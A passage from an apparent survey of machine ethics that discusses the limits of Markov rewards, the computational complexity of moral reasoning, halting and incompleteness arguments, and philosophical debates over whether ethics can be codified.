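Adding the past to the state solves this, but it can greatly increase the number of states. Thirty patients with two possible treatments each have more than a billion possible treatment histories. Equal treatment requires remembering only the first choice, a quota requires a running count, and other rules require other facts, so the designer has to decide which parts of the past are morally relevant before the agent starts learning. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because learning them becomes much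 harder as the history gets longer.

### Permissions and lotteries

Markov rewards also cannot always express that several options are equally permissible. Suppose a hospital has two doses of a drug and must keep at least one in reserve. The doctor may give a dose to A, to B or to neither, but not to both. Abel and colleagues proved that, for a task with this structure, no Markov reward makes the three permitted policies equally good and the fourth worse.

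A reward can still rank the forbidden policy last, for example by subtracting 1 for every dose. But any reward that does so must rank giving no doses first. If treating both patients scores lower than treating only B, A's dose must lower the total, and the same argument applies to B's dose. An agent that maximises the reward will therefore leave both patients untreated, although the rule allows it to treat one. Recording in the state whether A has had a dose solves this problem too.

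Memory does not help with a fair lottery. If two patients have an equal claim to one dose, many people would toss a coin. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no Markov reward can make such a random choice the only optimal policy. The reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and every policy that chooses from these sets is optimal. If choosing patient A or patient B at random is optimal, so is always choosing A. The designer can get around this by making "toss a coin" a separate action with a higher reward than choosing either patient directly.

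Abel and colleagues also devised a test for whether a task is expressible. It converts the required ranking of policies into linear inequalities, then finds rewards that satisfy them or determines that none exist. They applied it to random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, some tasks were inexpressible, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Random tasks are poor evidence of how often moral rules are inexpressible, but "treat both alike" accepts two policies that differ in every state, and tasks of that kind were the most often inexpressible.

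Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments, but not by the same reward in both. A designer who does not know whether a robot will work in a hospital or a private home may therefore be unable to write one reward that expresses its task in both places.

### How long a verdict takes

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. An algorithm runs in *polynomial* time if the number of steps is at most proportional to some fixed power of n, such as n². The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in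 NP. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different. If they are, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the difference with a salad bar. If each ingredient has its own taste score, one pass along the bar is enough to pick the good ones. If the taste depends on how the ingredients combine, finding the best salad may mean comparing every combination, and 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads. A relief agency choosing among 30 projects has the same problem if the projects help or hinder one another. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would take about a second for 30 projects and about 37 years for 60.

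The encodings differ greatly in cost:

| Computation | Worst case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a finished acyclic graph | Roughly proportional to the number of nodes and arrows | The program works through the graph once, in order |
| Finding the grounded extension of an argumentation framework | Polynomial | Each round settles at least one more argument, or the procedure stops |
| Deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension | NP-complete | There may be very many combinations to search |
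| Deciding whether formulas of standard deontic logic can all be true | PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as NP-complete and probably harder | Obligations about obligations can require a huge number of worlds |
| Proving a verdict in first-order logic | No limit | If there is no proof, the search may never end |

A framework with thirty unrelated conflicts, each between two arguments that attack each other, has more than a billion preferred extensions. Its grounded extension is empty, and a program can find it immediately. An advisor like Jiminy, which looks for reasonable ways to resolve a conflict, may therefore need far more computation than one that accepts only what is beyond dispute.

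A better definition of causation can also require more computation. HERA's but-for test recomputes the graph only once. With the Halpern–Pearl definition, the program correctly forbids pushing two men off the footbridge, but it may have to search through many settings of the other variables. If there are 20 of these variables, and the program can leave each one alone or set it to true or false, it has about 3.5 billion possible settings to search.

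Restricting the formulas often avoids the worst cases. Deontic satisfiability is merely NP-complete when no obligation contains another, and few moral codes need to state that something ought to be obligatory. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. But Welsh's burning-house example involves only a few people, objects and acts, so a program can replace "every act" with a list and check each one.

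### Hard problems in three moral traditions

Stenseke examined problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics and found that most are intractable, meaning no polynomial-time algorithm solves them. The problems are hardest when the agent has to meet the theory's ideal perfectly.

Stenseke attributes the computational difficulty of consequentialist reasoning to the number of possible plans, causal inference under uncertainty, and changing environments that the agent can only partly observe. An agent with four possible acts at each of 20 steps has more than a trillion plans to compare, even if it can predict the result of each one.

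Deontologists do not have to find the best plan, but Stenseke identifies hard problems in applying very general rules, in situations that depend on how other people respond, and in the logic and meaning of the rules. A ban on lying requires little forecasting, but a ban on doing anything that leads to a death requires as much as consequentialism does.

Stenseke connects virtue ethics with machine learning, and the problem there is how much an agent has to learn. Twenty yes-or-no features of a situation can combine in about a million ways. If the right verdicts followed no pattern, an agent could not use the cases it had seen to judge the rest. Alcaraz and colleagues' algorithm could learn from 200 cases because the graph had already ruled out most of the possible patterns.

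Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", but complexity alone does not establish this for every kind of decision. An algorithm can solve any NP-complete problem, though it may be too slow on large inputs if P and NP are different. Only an *undecidable* problem, which no algorithm solves in every case, rules out a perfect program altogether. The undecidable problems involve some unlimited element, such as a plan with no last step, so a robot choosing among six options and planning ten seconds ahead does not face them.

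A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in typical cases. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet modern solvers often handle industrial problems with millions of variables, and the provers for the data protection rules and the hospital robots took seconds at most. A program may also find a nearly optimal plan quickly when finding the best one is impractical.

People have no advantage over machines here, since a human planner has the same trillion plans to consider. Stenseke accepts this and argues that tractability limits what a moral theory can reasonably require of anyone. A utilitarian can reply that the theory defines the right act and was never meant as a method for finding it. That reply defends the theory, but a programmer still needs a method for choosing what the machine should do.

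### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard such problems are. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of constraints can all be true together when each joins at most three simple statements, or their negations, with "or". Trying every combination of n true-or-false variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n in the worst case, as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains.

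Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model discovered the result, which has a formal proof in Lean.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many problems require exponential time, and the refutation removes the basis for those claims. It also exposes a gap in Stenseke's account, which treats every problem outside polynomial time as taking at least exponential time. Some running times, such as 2 to the power of √n, grow faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. For 10,000 variables, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ steps, which is vastly fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but still far too many for any computer.

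OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) doesn't change what NP-hardness means, because whether P equals NP is still an open question. It also won't make ethical solvers faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That includes every input a computer could store.

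### Moral reasoning on a budget

Since no agent can consider everything, it has to decide where to spend its effort. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, model this choice using a graph in which the nodes are the people or groups affected and the arrows show who influences whom. The *breadth* of an agent's reasoning, b, is the number of nodes and arrows it represents. The *depth*, H, is the number of steps ahead that it simulates. An agent with a budget B must satisfy

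αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B,

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. If all three are 1 and the budget is 1,200, an agent with a breadth of 100 can look 11 steps ahead, while one with a breadth of 300 can look only three steps ahead. The formula covers the cost of representing the situation and simulating a plan. Kanwal and colleagues leave out the cost of searching for the best plan, which can grow exponentially, so the real limits may be much tighter.

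The example is an online platform with two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. The platform can sanction the extremists alone, or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but cause resentment later. The numbers are the total welfare the agent calculates for each option, so higher is better.

| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
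|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

An agent that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, which is worse by about 0.32 in the long run. An agent that groups the connector with the extremists makes the same mistake however far ahead it looks, because it must treat all three the same.

Kanwal and colleagues interpret moral theories as strategies for using limited effort. Utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth, while contractualists consider a few people's objections in great depth. Deontologists save effort by excluding some plans in advance. Virtuous agents put in most of the effort beforehand, when forming their habits, so they can act at once.

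This is a plausible account of why rules are useful. A rule against punishing people for whom they associate with would have led the short-sighted agent to the right answer. The account is less convincing as an explanation of what the theories disagree about, because its standard for all of them is how well they promote the same welfare total. Ross believed that a promise binds even when breaking it would do exactly as much good as keeping it, and that view does not depend on how much computing power an agent has.

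### The halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, argues that computers face a more fundamental obstacle than cost. Turing proved that no single program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Passamonti applies this to machines that have learned their moral principles from data:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation and in the time available.
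2. To decide whether an act is permissible, the machine has to check it against all its earlier moral commitments.
3. Nobody can tell from the machine's learned knowledge how it will behave in a new situation.
4. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can determine with certainty whether the machine will reach a decision or go on calculating forever.
5. The machine therefore cannot be a moral agent.

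In the example, a military drone is on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. It is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. Civilians gather near the target, and the drone starts to reconsider. If it never finishes reconsidering, it carries out its last decision and strikes, without having decided that the strike is still right.

Step 4 does not follow from Turing's theorem, which rules out a checker that works for all programs. Proving that a particular program stops is often easy, as with one that repeats a calculation 100 times. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each output, so it always stops, even if nobody understands what it has learned. A language model could in principle produce text indefinitely, but its designers can limit the length. Passamonti leaves open whether the argument also applies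 to top-down machines. These may be more exposed to the problem, since a first-order theorem prover can search forever.

A timer would also solve the drone's problem by aborting the mission if the program has not reached a decision after two seconds. The example is dangerous because "strike" is the default. "If in doubt, don't shoot" is a moral rule that a careful soldier might follow, and Passamonti counts a human operator's choice to continue as a decision. Passamonti could still object that obeying a timer is not deciding, but that disagreement would be about what counts as deciding, which Turing's theorem does not cover.

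People sometimes freeze, and nobody can guarantee in advance that they won't, though Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision. If a computer could simulate human reasoning, Turing's theorem would also rule out a universal checker for people. The claim that a computer could not simulate it would need a separate argument. Either way, requiring certainty that a decision will be reached would disqualify people as well as machines.

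Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no program can decide, for every program, whether its results have a given non-trivial property, so no test can determine for every program whether it always gives ethical answers. Designers can still verify particular systems, as Dennis and Fisher recommend for the smart home.

### Incompleteness

Elad Uzan bases a similar argument on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in an Aeon essay, "The incompleteness of ethics". *This incompleteness is all we have*, from (Roughly) Daily, quotes the essay at length. Uzan observes that ethical theories resemble theories in physics because they start from a few basic principles and derive more complex conclusions. An AI system can work out what follows from such principles. But Gödel showed that any logical system powerful enough to describe arithmetic is either inconsistent or incomplete. Uzan argues that this has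 deep consequences for ethics and asks whether there are true ethical propositions that no machine can prove.

Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, describes the gap as true mathematical statements that do not follow from the axioms. An ethical theory has such a gap only if it includes enough arithmetic, and many encodings do not. Propositional deontic logic is complete, meaning every valid formula has a proof. A normative graph adds up a finite list of weights, so it always produces a verdict. Even the general theory of whole-number addition, without multiplication, is complete.

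A theory that does include enough arithmetic can have undecidable moral statements. Suppose I promise to pay you ten pounds if G is true, where G is a statement about numbers that the theory's axioms can neither prove nor refute. The axioms then cannot settle whether I owe you the money, but only because they leave a mathematical question open. Uzan's argument needs an example in which the axioms leave the moral part of the question open, and Gödel's theorem does not provide one.

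People who reason from the same axioms cannot settle G either. They can adopt stronger axioms that settle it, but so can a program, and other statements will remain unsettled for both. People also judge many cases without deriving anything from axioms. The notebook *Gödel's Theorem* points out that the theorem applies to deduction from axioms, which is far from our only source of knowledge. A language model can also give a moral verdict without proving it, so Gödel's theorem does not prevent it from reaching one, though the verdict may be wrong.

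Hale (2019), in *Ethics in Computing*, takes these limits into account but concludes that computable procedures can match utilitarian and Kantian verdicts closely enough for practical use, though not exactly. One obstacle Hale identifies is in the moral theory itself. Under some probability distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution, extreme results are so common that no average exists. Expected utility is then undefined, so the theory gives no verdict, whether a person or a machine applies it. Setting a maximum and minimum for utility removes the problem.

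The halting and incompleteness arguments do not apply to a decision among a few options with a finite list of facts and a deadline. The program can check every option, or stop when time runs out and take a safe default. Its rules may still be incomplete in the ordinary sense, like the hospital code that had no instruction about life support. A designer who notices such a gap can fill it by adding a rule.

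## Whether ethics can be codified

*Codifiability* is the thesis that a finite set of statable principles can capture correct moral judgement. If it is true, a designer who keeps adding rules could in principle fill every gap. Several philosophers deny it. Their arguments are about morality rather than computers, so a faster machine or a richer logic would not refute them.

### What a virtuous person notices

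*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) starts with a kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. A kind person must be able to tell when someone's right to an action matters more than the upset it would cause someone else, so kindness takes more than gentleness towards people's feelings. Considerations from any two virtues can arise in the same situation, so McDowell treats virtue as a single ability to recognise what situations require.

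McDowell thinks that no adult's ability to make moral judgements consists of knowing principles and deducing a verdict from them and the facts of the case, as a theorem prover does. In his view, however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would eventually give an answer that seemed wrong to them. This could happen without their changing their mind, because the rules never fully expressed what they thought.

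He offers little direct evidence for this. He cites Aristotle's view that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and expects an unprejudiced reader to agree. Most of his effort goes into attacking a reason for disagreeing, which is the idea that anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule, even if they can't state it. The attack uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein:

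1. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000.
2. The pupil continues with 1004, 1008, and sincerely believes that this is going on in the same way.
3. Everything up to 1000 fitted the teacher's rule, so those steps did not show that the pupil had grasped that rule and not a different one.
4. The same is true of any finite series of steps, and of the pupil's remark "I'm adding 2 each time".

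McDowell thinks our confidence about what pupils will write next is justified. It depends on people sharing interests, reactions and a sense of what is similar to what, which Wittgenstein called a "form of life", rather than on a hidden mental mechanism. Even arithmetic depends on this background, so the same dependence is not an objection to moral judgement. A person who runs out of arguments about a hard case and can only say "Don't you see?" may still be right.

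The argument about the pupil defends uncodifiability against an objection but does not establish it, because it applies equally to "add 2", a code that a calculator can apply. The argument supports the claim that moral judgement could be rational without a code. The further claim that no code is possible rests on the failure of codes so far.

In place of deduction, McDowell describes a person seeing one fact as the salient reason to act. For example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Several facts could have moved this person to act, but they saw the friend's trouble as the salient one. McDowell thinks the salient reason in such cases *silences* the others instead of outweighing them, so for a brave person who ought to stand firm, the danger is no reason at all to run away.

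An undercutter in Alcaraz and colleagues' normative graphs has the same effect, since it cancels a reason whenever its own weight is above zero. But McDowell adds that whether courage requires facing a danger depends on how grave the danger is compared with the importance of the goal. The designer would therefore have to specify which combinations of danger and goal activate the undercutter, and McDowell denies that anyone can rank dangers against goals before encountering the situations.

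Even if he is right that people cannot state the principles, a computer might still judge as well as a virtuous person. He does not deny that a finite physical system can produce the judgements. A human brain is finite, and so is a trained neural network, which is a list of numbers that nobody knows how to restate as principles.

In *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, Seo and Thorson define a rule as a procedure that links conditions to consequences and contains variables, which a program fills in from the circumstances. They argue that ethical rules fit this definition, so a program can represent them. However, to apply the rule "pay before taking things out of a shop", the program must first recognise that it is in a shop, which requires further rules.

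Their example of a gap comes from the playwright Jean Kerr. Before a dinner party, she gave her sons a list of things not to do, such as using the guest towels. They then ate the daisies on the dining table, which she had not thought to forbid.

Following Wittgenstein, Seo and Thorson add that nobody can settle alone whether they are following a rule correctly, because that depends on a community of speakers who can recognise mistakes. If a diner miscalculates a tip, everyone else can agree on the right figure. But people may disagree about whether restraining someone counts as violence, and there may be no agreed community to decide. A program could apply a ban on violence consistently for years without anyone being able to establish whether it had done so correctly.

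### Facts that change sides

Jonathan Dancy went further than McDowell and attacked even the modest principles that Ross accepted, such as the principle that having made a promise is always a reason to keep it. *Generalists* hold that morality depends on principles, which *moral particularists* such as Dancy deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) traces Dancy's main argument to holism about reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another.

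The standard example is a funny remark. That a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but the context can change this:

| Context | Effect on the humour as a reason | Equivalent in a normative graph |
|---|---|---|
| The remark is also offensive | Defeats it, so that the humour is no reason at all | Undercutter |
| The mood is much too gloomy | Intensifies it | Amplifier |
| The listeners will appreciate it | Enables it, since without them it would be no reason | None, but the designer can make an unreceptive audience an undercutter |

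A normative graph can also represent a fact that is a reason for an action in one situation and against it in another. Suppose that humour is a reason for making a remark at a party and against making it at a funeral. The designer enters the humour twice, as a reason for the remark with a weight of 2 and as a reason against it with a weight of 3. A solemn occasion undercuts the first entry, and an occasion that is not solemn undercuts the second. The humour then counts 2 in favour at the party and 3 against at the funeral, and the graph is still finite.

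Generalists such as Pekka Väyrynen, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make the same point without graphs. Even if reasons depend on context, the dependence may follow a pattern that somebody can write down. On McKeever and Ridge's reading of Kant, for example, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the act is consistent with the categorical imperative. Kant would then be a holist, although few philosophers have been more committed to principles.

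Dancy replies that if reasons behave holistically, any principles that happened to fit them would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness is just pleasure without malice, it is no accident that pleasure counts in favour of something only when it is without malice.

Some philosophers avoid holism by including the context in the reason. On this view, a reason to make a remark might be that it is funny, inoffensive and welcome, rather than just that it is funny, and this fuller reason always counts in favour. But such detailed reasons seldom recur, so a program could learn little about one case from another.

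Selim Berker has a different objection to particularism. He uses the term "combinatorial function" for a procedure that takes all the reasons in a case, with their directions, and returns a verdict. In Alcaraz and colleagues' graphs, this function is addition. Berker argues that particularists must deny that anyone can state such a function in finite terms. But without a general account of how reasons combine, it becomes unclear what it means for a single fact to "count in favour" of anything. A programmer has the same difficulty, since an arrow has no effect on the verdict without a rule for combining it with other arrows.

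### Whether the exceptions run out

The generalist reply depends on the assumption that someone could list the facts that modify reasons. The list is always finite in a trivial sense. A robot that can distinguish only 12 yes-or-no facts can describe a case in only 4,096 ways, so a table with 4,096 rows could hold a verdict for every description.

Most philosophers also accept *supervenience*, the view that if two cases are the same in every non-moral respect, they are also the same morally. On this view, the complete non-moral facts of a case settle the correct verdict, but the 12 facts the robot can detect may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides refuse to call a table matching facts to verdicts a set of principles, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing.

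The cake example from the discussion of normative graphs shows why a useful list is harder to complete. The graph has seven facts and requires you to give the cake to your hungry niece, by a score of 4 to 2. If the cake contains nuts and she is allergic to them, the graph still requires you to give it to her. Adding the allergy as a reason against giving, with a weight of 5, reduces the score for giving to −1 and corrects the verdict. But she might also be diabetic, or fasting before an operation.

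A more general entry, such as "eating it would harm her", covers all these cases and shortens the list, but someone or something has to recognise which facts amount to harm. McDowell remarked that the terms in a universal formula would themselves give rise to hard cases. A short list of general reasons is therefore plausible only if it comes with a good classifier. Language models can help with the classification, but the system would then be only partly codified.

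Richard Holton suggests that moral principles contain a hidden clause, "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides this one given the facts. For example, an act is wrong if it is a lie and that's it. Default negation in answer set programming works in much the same way, but the program can only check for exceptions that somebody has encoded. In the cake case, it would find no exception because nobody had encoded one for nuts.

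Holton thinks that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. If so, a designer could write a correct program for any particular case but not one program for every case. Mark Lance and Margaret Little allow for still more exceptions. They hold that lying is wrong under normal conditions, and that conditions may be abnormal because the rule's purpose doesn't apply, as in a game where deception is part of the fun.

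McKeever and Ridge argue that the list of moral reasons and modifiers must be finite. They think that people with practical wisdom judge reliably in new circumstances, and that this would be impossible unless the reasons and modifiers were limited in number and worked in regular ways. Mark Schroeder and others reply that we gain knowledge in other areas without principles. Some critics doubt that anyone's moral wisdom extends to completely new circumstances, in which case there may be no such ability for a complete list to explain.

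Nobody has proved that ethics can be codified, or that it can't. No one has produced a complete list of ethical principles for ordinary life, but repeated failure doesn't show that no such list exists. A designer can often do without the answer, because an encoding with known gaps can still be a good guide. A principle can be useful as a *guide* without being a *standard* that explains why acts are right. For example, "buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice.

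Rules may guide people better than their own judgement does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research in other fields that mostly finds rules more accurate than experts. This is only indirect evidence about ethics, because moral verdicts can't be checked against outcomes the way medical predictions can. Generalists also argue that adopting a principle in advance protects against special pleading, in which people unconsciously interpret their duties to suit themselves. Dancy's remedy is to look at the case again as hard as one can, which generalists think is unrealistic. David McNaughton, a particularist, objects that people who rely on principles become inflexible and force new situations into familiar categories.

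### Machines without a form of life

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) applies these arguments to machines, considering only whether they could reliably do the right thing, not whether they could be conscious or responsible. Graff argues that reliably acting rightly in all areas of life requires moral sensitivity, an uncodified practical skill of noticing which features of a situation matter and how.

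A rule-based machine uses rules of the form F₁, …, Fₙ → A, where each F is a type of feature and A is an action. Suppose a care robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine and he refuses. Whether it should alert his family depends on his mental competence and on how his family treats him, which may be supportive or overbearing in countless ways and degrees. The designer could write "alert the family if they are appropriately concerned", but people express concern through their tone of voice, how often they visit and much else, so this condition needs rules of its own.

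Graff draws on Martha Nussbaum, who argues that the history two friends share may be unrepeatable and still matter morally. A rule can refer only to types of features that could recur. This is persuasive about friendship, but it does not show that rules cannot cover unique cases. The rule "keep your promises to your friends" applies to a unique friend and a unique promise, because its variables can stand for anyone and anything. Nussbaum needs a case in which two friendships share every repeatable feature yet call for different treatment, and such a case is hard to describe without mentioning a difference that could recur.

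Neural networks seem to avoid the problem because they extract features from raw data. One early network learned from the moral intuitions of 60 college students and applied them to new cases with some accuracy. Graff uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning a rule to argue that any finite set of training examples is compatible with indefinitely many ways of continuing. People mostly continue in the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing that networks lack.

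In another example, a care robot learns to stop a patient on a strict gluten-free diet from buying bread. If it has learned only to react to anything that looks like bread, it will also stop him from buying gluten-free bread when that becomes available. One image classifier made a stranger mistake, labelling a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for a person to notice.

Graff accepts that more training data has worked for images and language but doubts that it will work for morality. Moral situations keep changing with new technologies, and they involve several senses and shared memories, which are hard to put into training data. People can correct one another with an explanation, a question such as "How would you feel?" or a certain tone of voice. According to Graff, a network can only be retrained and can't show that it has understood the point.

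That last claim is no longer true of the leading systems. A language model can take an explanation in words as input, can describe a situation from another person's point of view, and has been trained on text about gluten-free bread. Zhu and Lazar's models also listed most of the considerations that philosophers thought relevant to a dilemma. The objection is still a reason to be careful about what counts as evidence of understanding. When a person says "I see your point", we rely on a shared background to judge whether they mean it. A model that produces the same words may not have the same understanding.

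McDowell was also less sceptical than this use of his argument suggests. He allowed that a scientific account of a physical mechanism could give us good reason to expect certain behaviour. Engineers can't rely on sharing a form of life with a network, but they can test it on many new cases and study its internal workings. Neither method guarantees how the network will behave, but we have no such guarantee about people either.

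Graff thinks machines may still suit limited domains in which designers can list nearly all the relevant features and state, without exceptions, how they matter. The best candidates are public decisions that ought to be impersonal. One is disaster triage, in which medical staff often use checklists or decision trees to decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone.

Public decisions are not always suitable for codification, however. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often because of innocent administrative mistakes. Some politicians and journalists concluded that officials had relied too much on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to consider individual cases. It is hard to write a general rule for telling an honest mistake from fraud.

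### Representing what matters and how

Even a moral theory with a finite set of principles may not fit a given structure. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) provides a way to check, representing a theory's verdicts as a *rightness function* R. For each context K, [K] is the set of available options and R(K) is the set of permitted options in [K].

Many encodings compute R from a ranking. With x ≽ y for "x ranks at least as high as y", the permitted options are

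R(K) = {x in [K] : x ≽ y for every y in [K]}.

Some ethical theories can be represented as a ranking of options, but others cannot. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. If the plate holds a big, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take the medium one. If someone else has already taken the big slice, the medium one is now the biggest and is forbidden. No single ranking of the slices fits both verdicts, because the first requires the medium slice to rank at least as high as the small one and the second requires it to rank lower.

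A designer could redescribe the options so that "the medium slice when there is a bigger one" and "the medium slice when there isn't" count as different options. But if every option includes its whole context, no option occurs twice. Some ranking will then fit any set of verdicts, so the ranking explains nothing.

Dietrich and List instead describe a theory by which properties of the options matter in each context and which sets of properties outweigh which others. The polite guest's theory is simple in this form, since the property that matters is being the biggest slice on offer, which counts against taking the slice. A program that stores a fixed score for each slice can't represent this theory, but a normative graph can do so with one reason, as long as its program works out which slice is biggest each time.

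This representation also distinguishes theories that give the same verdicts for different reasons. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism largely agree about what to do. If he was right, a ranking could reproduce the verdicts of all three but would not show which theory it came from. An encoding meant to give reasons as well as verdicts needs both of Dietrich and List's components.

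### Turning rules into rankings

*Consequentializing* a theory means restating it as a ranking of outcomes, so that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. This would help programmers, who have good methods for maximising a number. The usual test of whether a theory can be restated this way is the rule that one must not kill, even to prevent two killings by other people.

Suppose that there are two possible outcomes. In the first, Ann kills one person and nobody else kills anyone. In the second, Bob and Carl each kill one person and Ann kills nobody. Now consider two separate situations:

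| Who is choosing | If they kill | If they refrain | What the rule requires | Ranking this needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | First outcome | Second outcome | Refrain | Second above first |
| Bob | Second outcome | First outcome | Refrain | First above second |

The two verdicts require ranking the same two outcomes in opposite orders, so no single ranking can produce both. The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking. If a killing by the agent scores −10 and a killing by anyone else scores −1, Ann should refrain, because she gets −10 for killing and −2 for refraining. Bob should also refrain, because he gets −11 for killing (Carl kills too) and −1 for refraining.

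With these scores, if Ann could prevent 11 killings by others, refraining would score −11 and she would be required to kill. An absolute ban requires a ranking that considers her own killings first, however many killings others commit. Even then, she would be required to kill one person today if this were the only way to stop herself from killing two tomorrow. Anyone who thinks the rule also forbids this needs a ranking that depends on the time as well.

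Some philosophers dispute that such rules need a different ranking for each agent. *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* defends a theory that assesses outcomes in the first person, and claims that this theory allows the rules without making value relative to agents. Dougherty (2011) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that some versions of deontology don't need agent-relative principles. For a programmer, a first-person ranking is close to the usual solution. Every robot could use the same scores, −10 for "I kill" and −1 for "someone else kills", provided that its program can identify which robot "I" refers to.

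Some structures already record who performs an act. Welsh's relation Forbidden(robot, act) names the agent, and a reward in reinforcement learning can penalise the learner's own acts. The difficulty arises mainly in programs that add up harm regardless of who causes it.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that several kinds of moral theory cannot be recast as forms of consequentialism. He defines consequentialism precisely enough to show that the label does not fit every theory. *An Investigation into the Formal Representation of Normative Moral Theories* (2026) lists the features that cause trouble: moral dilemmas, verdicts that depend on the agent or on the other options, and *supererogation*, or going beyond one's duty.

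Supererogatory acts, which are good but not required, are a problem for any program that permits only the best option. If donating a kidney to a stranger does more good than keeping it, the program makes the donation a duty. Dietrich and List suggest adding a second function that selects the permitted options a saint or hero would choose. The function that determines which options are permitted would then have to allow more than the best one, for example every option above some minimum score.

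### Why the highest score always permits something

*A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines a genuine moral dilemma as a situation in which the agent acts wrongly whatever she does, and in which blame or guilt would be appropriate. In terms of the rightness function, R(K) is empty. Suppose a doctor has carelessly promised the last dose of a drug to each of two patients. Some philosophers would say that she wrongs someone whichever promise she keeps.

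No method that permits the highest-scoring options can give this verdict, as long as the number of options is finite and there is at least one. The proof is short:

1. Let the options have the scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Start by remembering the first option.
2. Go through the others in order. Whenever one has a higher score than the remembered option, remember it instead.
3. After each step, the remembered option scores at least as high as every option examined so far.
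4. After n − 1 comparisons, it scores at least as high as all n options. It therefore has the highest score, and the method permits it.

If breaking either promise scores −5, the doctor's options tie and the method permits both. Lowering both scores to −5,000 makes no difference, because the method only compares the options with each other.

The proof depends on its assumptions. If there were infinitely many options with scores of 0, ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, none would be the highest. A ranking that puts A above B, B above C and C above A also has no top. If two options are not ranked against each other, the formula for R(K) permits neither, because neither ranks at least as high as the other. The designer could instead write a program that permits every option that no other option beats, which would permit both.

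The encodings differ in how they treat such cases:

| Encoding | Can it forbid every option? |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian sums and normative graphs | No, because some option has the highest total |
| Drechsler and Plump's numbered priorities | No, because comparing violations in order of priority ranks all the options |
| Standard deontic logic | No, because its axiom against conflict turns a dilemma into a contradiction |
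| Sileno and Zurek's directives | Yes, if each option violates one |
| Berreby and colleagues' ban on causing deaths | Yes, as in the case of the three treatments |
| Grounded extension of an argumentation framework | It may accept no option, but this means that the conflict is unresolved, not that every option is wrong |

A designer who believes in dilemmas could add a minimum score. If an option needs at least −3 to be permitted, both of the doctor's options are forbidden. She still has to act, so the program should also report which option is least bad, as a recommendation separate from the deontic status. McDowell likewise distinguishes acting satisfactorily from "making the best of a bad job". However, a minimum based on total scores could also forbid every option open to a doctor who had promised nothing and had too little of the drug. It would be better to apply the minimum only to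 wrongs the agent commits.

Another solution is to keep the highest-score rule but report the duties that the chosen option violates. The program would permit the doctor to treat either patient and add that she owes the other an apology. Normative graphs already contain the information for this, since an outweighed promise keeps its weight.

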